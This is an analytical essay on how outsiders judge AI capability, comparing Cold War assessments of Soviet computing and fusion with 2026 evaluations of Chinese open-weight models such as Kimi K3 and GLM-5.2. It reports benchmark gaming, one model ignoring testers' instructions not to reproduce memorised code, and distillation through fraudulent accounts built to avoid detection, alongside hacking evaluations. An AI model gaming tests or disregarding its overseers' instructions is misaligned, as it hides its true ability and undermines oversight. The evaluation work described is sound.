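A panel like this could tell a strong result from a weak one, which a translator or general analyst often couldn't, and its members knew which laboratories did careful work. But being able to judge a theory didn't qualify them to estimate how many machines a factory in Minsk would deliver the next year, and they would have needed other sources for that.

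By the 1980s, Soviet hardware clearly lagged behind Soviet theory. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up* found the largest shortfalls in supercomputers and high-performance magnetic disks. The agency did not expect a Soviet supercomputer before 1985, while an American company had delivered the first commercial one in 1976. Soviet disks were about a decade behind. Two decades earlier, the agency had rated Soviet research on several kinds of machine intelligence as comparable with American research.

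Overall, open literature was good evidence of ideas and individual skill but poor evidence of production and deployment. Anyone with the training could check Ufimtsev's mathematics on the page, in Ohio or in Moscow, but a paper's readers could not check whether a factory would make the thing it described, how many it would make or whether they would work. The best information about those matters came from complaints, visits and personal contacts, and even these could mislead about timing. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that almost exactly ten years earlier a senior official of the Soviet Academy had told the journal's staff of a decision to build a family of computers closely modelled on IBM's System/360. The official Soviet history dated the decision to December 1969, and the first machines reached customers only in the early 1970s. The tip was correct,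 but anyone who had expected the computers in 1966 would have been about six years early.

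## What a paper proves and what downloadable weights prove

A tester in Washington can run an open-weight Chinese model soon after its release, which no American analyst could do with a Soviet computer. Such tests provide better evidence on some questions than anything the CIA had on Soviet cybernetics, but on others they are hardly an improvement.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence states use to judge each other into *signals* and *indices*. A signal is a statement or gesture that a government can make as easily when it is false as when it is true, such as an ambassador saying that his country wants peace. An index is hard to fake because it comes from the thing itself. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000, noted that scholars now usually speak of "cheap talk" and "costly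 signals" instead. "Index" suits AI better, because weights are convincing if the model writes working code, however much the developer spent on it.

Jervis also studied how states manipulate indices. A government that knows what its rival looks for can arrange for the rival to see it. In 1955, by most accounts, the Soviet air force flew the same few bombers past a Moscow air show several times, and American observers counted them as separate aircraft and so overestimated the number of bombers.

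Kimi K3's release in July 2026 produced almost every kind of evidence within two weeks. Moonshot first claimed that the model performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. That claim was a weak signal because it was easy to make. Moonshot also admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The admission deserves more trust than the claim, for the same reason that Soviet complaints about computers were better evidence than Soviet plans.

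Krywko reported that Moonshot's benchmark table put K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5. Such a table is only the company's own claim, but a company that plans to release the weights risks being caught if it exaggerates, because others will soon run the same tests. Moonshot also sold access to K3 through its own service from the first day. Customers of such a service can see how the model really behaves, but the developer controls the machines and could change the model at any time.

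| What outsiders get | What they can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Press claim | Almost nothing at first | The company picks the words and the comparison |
| Benchmark table | Little, until others can run the model | The developer picks the tests and settings |
| Paper on a method | Whether the method works when others try it | The developer may leave out steps and failures |
| Access through a service | How the system behaves that day | The developer runs the machines |
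| Weights | How the model behaves, for as long as anyone cares to test it | The developer may have trained on the test questions or on a rival's outputs |

People don't always prefer the better evidence. Yarhi-Milo, who studied how states judge their adversaries' intentions, argued that personal biases and organisational habits affect which indicators people find credible, so political leaders and intelligence services trust different ones. The day after K3's launch, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which relied heavily on the Arena leaderboard. The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, called the article's conclusion wrong and complained that officials in Washington had several times before been convinced that American leadership was over because of one impressive benchmark.

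### The lower-bound argument

The case for treating weights as an index goes like this:

1. The weights run on the tester's own machines.
2. The ability that the tests measure is real.
3. The ability is the developer's own.
4. So the developer can do at least this much.

Tests of a downloaded model show that its developer is at least as capable as the results suggest. The developer may have held back a stronger model or weakened this one before releasing it, and testers may fail to get the best out of it. The conclusion still holds in all these cases, because the developer is more capable than it looks. It fails only if something makes the developer look stronger than it is.

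The main obstacle to running the weights is money. K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and *Morningstar* quoted a price of $4 million to $6 million for each rack of Nvidia machines that can run the model well. A government laboratory can rent such a rack, but many university groups can't. Once the model is running, though, the developer can't interfere. Testers in London and Washington can confirm that they have identical files, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test on the same model years later.

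### Training on the test

Tests can exaggerate a model's ability through *contamination*, which means that the questions or answers were in its training data. The model then recalls some answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model would truly solve a share *p* of the questions but has memorised a share *c* of them, picked at random. Its score will be:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

A model that has memorised the answers to 20 percent of a benchmark's questions and can solve 70 percent of the rest will score 76 percent, beating a model that has memorised none and scores 75. Outsiders can rarely work out the memorised share, because developers seldom publish their training data. This contamination may be accidental, since people post benchmark questions on the websites that developers collect text from.

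After K3's launch, people on social media accused Moonshot of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on standard tests at the expense of ordinary usefulness. Semafor made the same complaint about Chinese open-weight models in general and compared benchmarks to take-home tests. Zvi thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical work. He also noted that all its benchmark scores came from its highest effort setting, which typically used far more text than its American rivals did in similar tests. These are good reasons not to take Moonshot's table at face value, though they don't prove that the company trained K3 on the answers.

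Testers can avoid this problem with downloadable weights, which don't change after release. K3 can't have memorised a question written in August 2026, and it can't look up the answer if the tester keeps it offline. A model available only through a service gives weaker assurance, because the developer may have updated it since the question was written, and may have seen the questions when the tester submitted them.

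The British and American governments' test of K3's hacking skills included ExploitBench, which used 41 flaws found after 2023 in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Information about some of these flaws was presumably online before Moonshot finished training K3, so contamination could have helped it. K3 still scored 32.2 percent, against 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never gained full control of a target, while the American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks.

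The other part was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Memorised answers help less here because the model has to respond to what it finds on each machine. K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well, since one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. But that success shows that an open Chinese model can carry out the whole attack on a network with no active defenders.

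### Whether the ability is borrowed

The longest argument over Chinese models is about distillation. In textbook distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from all the probabilities a "teacher" model assigns to possible next words, such as 90 percent for one word and 8 percent for another. A rival that buys access to a closed model mostly gets finished text and has to train on that instead.

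In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. About 3.4 million of them came from Moonshot, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that laboratories use on their own models, but objected to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms. OpenAI has made similar accusations, and Beijing has rejected them as baseless, according to DW.

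On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3. He wrote that the company had a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic thanked him and that the Chinese embassy called the claims "entirely unfounded".

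Many specialists didn't believe him, mainly because of the dates. Fable 5 became public on 1 July, and K3 came out about two weeks later. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quoted a sarcastic post by Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, said there was not enough time to distil that much data, train a model and release it. Critics also complained that the government had offered no evidence.

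The dates are a good argument about Fable, but that argument doesn't apply to older versions of Claude, which Moonshot could have used for months. A screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude, and *The Insider* reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. K3 probably learned from text that Claude wrote. Some of that text may have been on the public internet, so this doesn't settle whether Moonshot collected it on purpose. Anthropic's description of the fake accounts makes that more likely.

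In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, places most distillation in *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns to reproduce good example answers. A laboratory does this after training the model on a huge amount of text, along with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. To distill, the laboratory collects something like a million questions, has a stronger model answer them with its reasoning included, and trains its own model on the results. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a model moves into a field where its developer is far behind, such as advanced physics.

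After that, Lambert says, a model still needs a great deal of work to get anywhere near K3. The laboratory has to produce and filter more examples and run extensive reinforcement learning, for which a model like Fable would be too expensive a teacher. The strongest model is often not the best teacher anyway. He concludes that Fable probably had no effect on K3 and that distillation matters less as laboratories rely more on reinforcement learning. Zvi, by contrast, thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, is clearly part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it.

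*The Decoder* suggested that the hacking tests supported the accusation, but its argument is weak. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of advanced hacking and might be weak at hacking but strong elsewhere, as K3 was. But a company that spent little effort on hacking would produce the same pattern, and the American models in the comparison had their safeguards switched off.

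On the published evidence, K3 probably gained some of its ability from other models, though the White House's specific claim about Fable remains unproven. Distillation is also not unique to China. Elon Musk testified that his company had distilled OpenAI's models to build its Grok chatbot, according to the Italian report *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?* in Punto Informatico.

An outsider can still learn a good deal by studying a distilled model. Where K3's ability came from doesn't affect what a hacker could do with it. K3 also shows that Moonshot can train and run an enormous model, which takes skilled people and a lot of equipment. Lambert argues that if copying answers were enough, everyone could match K3 by training on its outputs, and nobody has.

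But a distilled model is poor evidence of what its maker could do without the teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up, and that overtaking the leaders requires better algorithms and data of its own. A model like K3 therefore sets a lower bound on what its maker can do with access to American models. Hancock expects that Chinese progress would slow without those models but continue. Similarly, the Soviet computers modelled on IBM's System/360 proved that Soviet factories could build such machines, but not that Soviet engineers would have designed them.

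### What the weights show and what they hide

Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and architecture. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes K3's mixture-of-experts design and Moonshot's own version of *attention*, the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text to each other. A reader commenting on *On Kimi K3* noted that only about 104 billion of K3's weights are active at any moment. The same reader could only infer from Anthropic's prices that Fable was roughly twice the size of Opus.

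The weights don't reveal how the developer prepared its training data, as ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, pointed out. They don't reveal the total computing power either, because it depends on the amount of data. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens of training text

A *token* is a word or a piece of a word. K3's 104 billion active weights imply about 620 billion operations per token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total was about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and if it used 30 trillion, about 2 × 10²⁵. An outsider can't determine from the weights how many tokens Moonshot used, so estimates by groups such as Epoch AI rest partly on what developers report. Epoch AI puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

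The weights also don't show what hardware a model was trained on. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules keep from China, and had used others in Thailand. Downloading K3 can't confirm the allegation, because a model trained on smuggled chips looks the same as one trained on legal ones.

### DeepSeek's six million dollars

DeepSeek's training cost is the best-known example of a claim that downloadable weights could not confirm. According to its December 2024 technical report on V3, the model that later became the basis for R1, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. It said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Much of the coverage in January 2025 left out that condition,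 and people compared the figure with the entire budgets of American companies. Zvi likened this to saying that DeepSeek "spent a lot less on apples than OpenAI spent on food".

An outsider can check whether DeepSeek's numbers are consistent. V3 has 37 billion active weights, which anyone can confirm from the download, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the reported 2.788 million chip-hours, this is about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, or roughly a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A well-run training job can reach that speed, so the claim is plausible. But outsiders can't verify the tokens or the hours, and if DeepSeek had used twice as much of each, the calculated speed per chip would be the same.

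The bigger dispute is about what the figure leaves out, namely salaries, failed experiments, data and the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though that could be well off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the time that one of his company's best models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He was defending his company, but he was comparing one training run with another. On that basis DeepSeek was several times cheaper, which is impressive but far short of the hundredfold difference some people imagined.

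The peer-reviewed paper on R1 appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. In it, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. That figure excludes the cost of V3, though some readers took it for the whole cost of R1. Adding V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the earlier research.

Peer review improved the evidence. The referees asked whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately copied their reasoning, but that V3's training text came from the web and included answers those models had written. Scientists could also test R1's published training method on other models. But journal referees review what a company sends them and don't audit its spending, so the cost figures were still the company's own claims after publication in *Nature*.

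### The T-3 tokamak

Soviet fusion research is a historical test of how much independent measurement adds to a paper. In 1968 physicists from the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow told a conference in Novosibirsk that their T-3 tokamak had heated its *plasma*, a gas so hot that electrons break free from their atoms, to about 10 million degrees. The machine had held the heat for more than 10 milliseconds, ten times longer than any other fusion device, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*.

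Western physicists had reasons for doubt. Experiments on other machines had led many of them to believe that plasmas would lose heat faster as they got hotter. Lyman Spitzer, who directed the Princeton fusion laboratory, argued that the Soviet methods of measuring temperature were unreliable (Smirnov 2009, *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990*). A decade earlier, the British had also embarrassed themselves by taking particles from their own machine, ZETA, as a sign of fusion before learning that instabilities in the plasma were producing them.

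The head of the Soviet programme, Lev Artsimovich, invited the doubters to come and measure for themselves. Britain's Culham Laboratory had the best instrument for the job, and in the spring of 1969 its team set up five tonnes of equipment in Moscow. They used *Thomson scattering*, which involves firing a laser into the plasma and collecting the small amount of light that bounces off the electrons. Fast-moving electrons change the light's colour slightly, so a hotter plasma produces a wider spread of colours. The amount of scattered light gives the plasma's density.

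It nearly failed because the plasma was so bright that it drowned out the signal from the team's planned long laser pulse. *Derek Robinson* (Connor and Windsor, 2011), a memoir of one of the team's members, describes how Robinson fitted a fast optical switch while his British colleagues were briefly at home. The new pulse had a tenth of the energy but lasted only 20 to 30 billionths of a second, so it stood out against the glow.

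By 6 August they had 88 results, with temperatures above 1,000 electronvolts, or more than 10 million degrees. The density was about 50 percent higher than the Soviets' own method had suggested. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (Peacock, Robinson, Forrest and colleagues, 1969) reported temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts and agreement with other methods wherever a direct comparison was possible.

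The British brought their own instrument, but the Soviets owned and ran the machine. Someone who tests a model through its developer's service is in roughly the same position. The visit also depended on Artsimovich's goodwill, only months after Soviet tanks had entered Prague. The Princeton laboratory then converted its main machine into a tokamak and within about six months had matched T-3's results, so American physicists could test the idea without Soviet permission.

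## Measuring the gap from downloaded models

American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it on their own computers. CAISI, the American government's AI testing office, did this in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and estimated that the model was about six months behind the American frontier. Other testers' estimates for Chinese models in 2026 ranged from about two months to about eight, partly because they tested different models and used different methods.

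### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using a paid service from Z.ai or another company, because the results there might differ. It used a version with the weights rounded from 16 bits per number to 8, which saves memory, because Z.ai seems to serve its customers the same version.

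A mistake at this stage could make a good model look bad. To rule that out, CAISI repeated two tests that Z.ai had already reported, one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and one from a high-school mathematics contest (AIME 2026), and reproduced the company's scores. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for the mathematics tests, added a Z.ai prompt that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without that prompt the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. The leading models are usually within 5 points of one another on those tests, so leaving out the prompt could have produced a false gap.

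CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services. It used versions without the outer safeguards that ordinary customers encounter, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

On tasks that take many steps at a computer, a model often does better if it can work for longer. CAISI therefore gave every model the same control program and a fixed budget, counted in weighted tokens:

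weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The limit was 1 million weighted tokens for most hacking puzzles and for PortBench, and 500,000 for fixing bugs. PortBench is the only capability test in the set that CAISI keeps private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on its tasks. In each task, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases show how much of the new version works.

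The table lists the results beside those from CAISI (2026), an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the office published in May. The figures are rounded percentages. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model from February 2026, and GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model from April.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
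| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | not in the set | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in public code) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |

The Chinese models match or beat Opus 4.6 on the exam questions in the lower rows but are far behind it on the tests in the upper rows. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 by 4 points at fixing bugs in public code and by 18 points on the private PortBench. Contamination may explain some of the difference between these gaps, but PortBench is also harder.

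### One scale for every model

To say how far behind a model is overall, CAISI has to combine these scores. It uses *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the ability of all the students and the difficulty of all the questions together. In the version CAISI uses, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

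p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is easier to follow in terms of *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this formula, a given difference in ability always multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the task. CAISI sets its scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

factor = 10^(difference in points / 400)

A difference of 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by the square root of ten, about 3.16. If the weaker model has a 50 percent chance, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 3.16 to 1, or about a 76 percent chance. The same 200 points raise a 10 percent chance to 26 percent but a 90 percent chance only to 97 percent, so very easy tests barely separate models.

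In May CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260, each with a margin of error of about 28 points. The 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's, so it should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance. Total benchmark scores differ by less, because most benchmarks include some tasks that every model solves and some that none does.

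Evaluators don't have to run every test on every model. When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, it fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including some old ones it no longer runs on new models. It could also estimate V4's score on the hacking puzzles from a sample of them.

The drawback is that each model gets a single number for ability. The formula assumes that a stronger model has the better chance on every task, but the table shows this is false. V4 beats Opus 4.6 on contest mathematics and loses to it badly on PortBench. The fit averages over such conflicts, so the result depends on how much weight each kind of test gets. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI weighted five fields equally: hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Counting only science and mathematics would have put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6.

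### From points to months

The lag is the time between two release dates:

lag = release date of the model − release date of the earlier rival model that matches it

GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, scored about the same overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so it lagged by about six months. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months.

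Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. DeepSeek's claims for V4 held up less well. By DeepSeek's own data, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 does match Opus 4.6 on many public tests, so DeepSeek could get its result by choosing which tests to report, without inventing any data.

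The same lag in months can correspond to gaps of different sizes. If GPT-5 stood at about 800 points in August 2025, as the match with V4 implies, the American frontier gained about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6 and another 260 in the two months or so to GPT-5.5. If it had kept to the slower pace, a model eight months behind would have been about 265 points short of the frontier, with odds of less than 5 to 1 against it. V4 was 460 points short, with odds of 14 to 1 against it. The lag shows how long ago an American company was at V4's level, not how long DeepSeek will take to reach GPT-5.5's.

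### Other measurements

Britain's institute tested the same two Chinese models only on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months the institute measured privately through most of 2025. Its larger test had 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that need ten years' experience in security. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 performed like Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

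The other test was the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the institute later used on Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4 did worse than a model that was already behind the frontier when it came out. AISI puts less trust in this result because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stops at step 11 lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of its plan.

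UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together but did not publish an estimate of its lag in months, which was sensible because K3's overall score rested on one benchmark. K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 32 percent to 24 percent on ExploitBench and by 17 steps to 11 in the network attack, where the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

Private groups measure the gap in their own ways. Epoch AI compares the best open-weight model with the best closed one on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research rated hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals. The engineer Sebastian Raschka finds the date each open model's weights came out, then looks for the earlier closed model that scored at least as well. He uses one old version of an index by the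 firm Artificial Analysis because the firm keeps changing the current one, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

| Tester | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, four fields | about 6 months (4 in hacking) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
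| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open and closed models on 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Open and closed models on a fixed index, 2024 to 2026 | mostly 2 to 6 months |

Most of these measurements compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Raschka's list includes American open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days behind) and Amazon's Ergo (175 days). But the strongest open models in 2026 were Chinese, so the two comparisons differ little.

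The nine-month gap in some headlines was a projection, not a measurement. In Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, it was an estimate of how far the gap might grow if tighter chip controls and defences against distillation take effect. The projection started from an estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser.

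### Why the figures differ

The choice of tests probably affects the measured gap most. Since at least late 2025, Chinese models have been closest to American ones on exam questions and furthest behind on long practical tasks. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93 percent on a set of contest mathematics problems, slightly ahead of GPT-5. On the hacking test Cybench, it solved 40 percent of the tasks, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5, and even OpenAI's open-weight model did better than Kimi.

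CAISI also changed its tests. Its evaluation of V4 included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, but the 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall score did not include it. On the tests used for both models, GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead of V4 only in hacking, yet CAISI matched it to an American model four months newer than the one it matched to V4. The change of tests, rather than Chinese progress, probably explains some of the narrowing of the estimated gap from eight months to six.

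The same thing can happen with private indexes. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis had revised its main index and added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the new version, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On Raschka's old index, Kimi scored 337 and Claude scored 368.

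The size of the gap also depends on which American models are used for comparison. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 percent, far below the 76 percent average of the leading American models in the same joint test, but close to the scores CAISI had measured two weeks earlier for Opus 4.8 (38 percent) and GPT-5.5 (41 percent). Comparing scores across the two tests is only roughly valid, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in CAISI's own test and 24 percent in the joint one. Testers also have to decide whether a model available only to selected customers, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, counts as released.

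Evaluators also choose how many tokens each model may use. When Lyptus limited OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex to 2 million tokens, the model had a 50% chance of solving tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that this task length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the higher limit made as much difference as ten months of progress, which is longer than any of the lags in the table.

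Testers usually set the limit in tokens, but a hacker would care more about money. AISI estimates that a full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4, so someone could run V4 about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs might help on tasks where V4 sometimes succeeds, but they would not help much if it kept getting stuck at the same step. Measuring the lag with equal tokens can therefore make cheap models look weaker than they would with equal spending.

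Finally, the lag depends on which date the tester counts to. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when K3.1 Pro came out. Counting to 3 December gives a lag of 93 days, although neither model had changed. Raschka counts to the release of the weights, which puts Kimi K3 at 95 days. Moonshot had started selling access to K3 11 days before that, so counting to the launch would give 84.

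### GLM-5.3 and its many testers

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and so many groups tested its hacking ability that their methods can be compared on a single model.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it lagged American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry used Epoch AI's hacking index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and estimated a lag of six to seven months.

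Anthropic's results fit CAISI's better. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. The comparison is fairly believable because, although Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to call a free rival dangerous, it gains nothing from showing that the rival has nearly caught up with its own product.

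The security firm Irregular saw a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Astra came out in September, so this comparison is with a newer frontier model. Irregular also noticed that GLM-5.3 kept reproducing code from memory after the testers had told it not to. A tester who looked only at the scores would have counted the resulting correct answers as successes.

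Japan's AI safety institute, part of a government technology agency, published its own assessment on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

A Chinese model came first in one test. The Israeli firm A Security built web applications with planted flaws, so no model could have trained on them, and ran seven models inside its own attack software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent, matching the best closed model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference between 93 and 86 percent is one flaw. The five closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and the test included none from Anthropic. The result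 shows that Chinese models are good at finding ordinary flaws in websites, which is much easier than taking over a browser.

### Objections to the official figures

CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the findings as proof of American dominance. In evaluating Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI also scored how often the model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which is unrelated to its capability. Outsiders can't check PortBench, the test on which Chinese models do so badly.

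CAISI says it chose the tests for the DeepSeek evaluation before seeing any results, which protects against picking unflattering tests. That protection covers only one evaluation, not changes between evaluations. CAISI also publishes its formula, settings and scores. Eight of the nine benchmarks in GLM-5.2's table are public, so Z.ai could rerun those and complain if the numbers were wrong. Other testers, using their own private tasks, also find a lag of months. AISI may slightly overstate the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best out of open models and thinks its set-up slightly underestimates them.

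Public leaderboards tend to show a smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the best Chinese model was 3 percent behind the best American one on the LiveBench ranking, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But a percentage gap shrinks as the leaders approach the maximum score, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a ranking for difficult software projects.

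Tests that are too easy can hide the gap. Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation company Vals AI had seven Chinese and American models build the same online coffee shop, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test was more useful for comparing prices, which were $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Fable 5. For a business that needs an online shop, price may be the only difference that matters.

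These results leave little doubt that the best released Chinese models are behind the best American ones, probably by four to eight months on hard practical tasks and by much less on exam questions. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown such a lag, yet people in Washington keep describing China as about to catch up. The evaluations don't show which kind of task matters more, and someone who cares mostly about cheap software for ordinary businesses could reasonably see the two countries as nearly level.

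### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese testers can't download and test GPT-5.5 as CAISI did GLM-5.2, because OpenAI doesn't release the weights. They have to use an online service, which is also difficult to access. OpenAI blocked requests from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in 2025. Testers can presumably still get access through foreign cloud providers or partners abroad. Unlike CAISI, they are unlikely to get versions without the safeguards, so when a model refuses a task, they may not learn whether it can do it.

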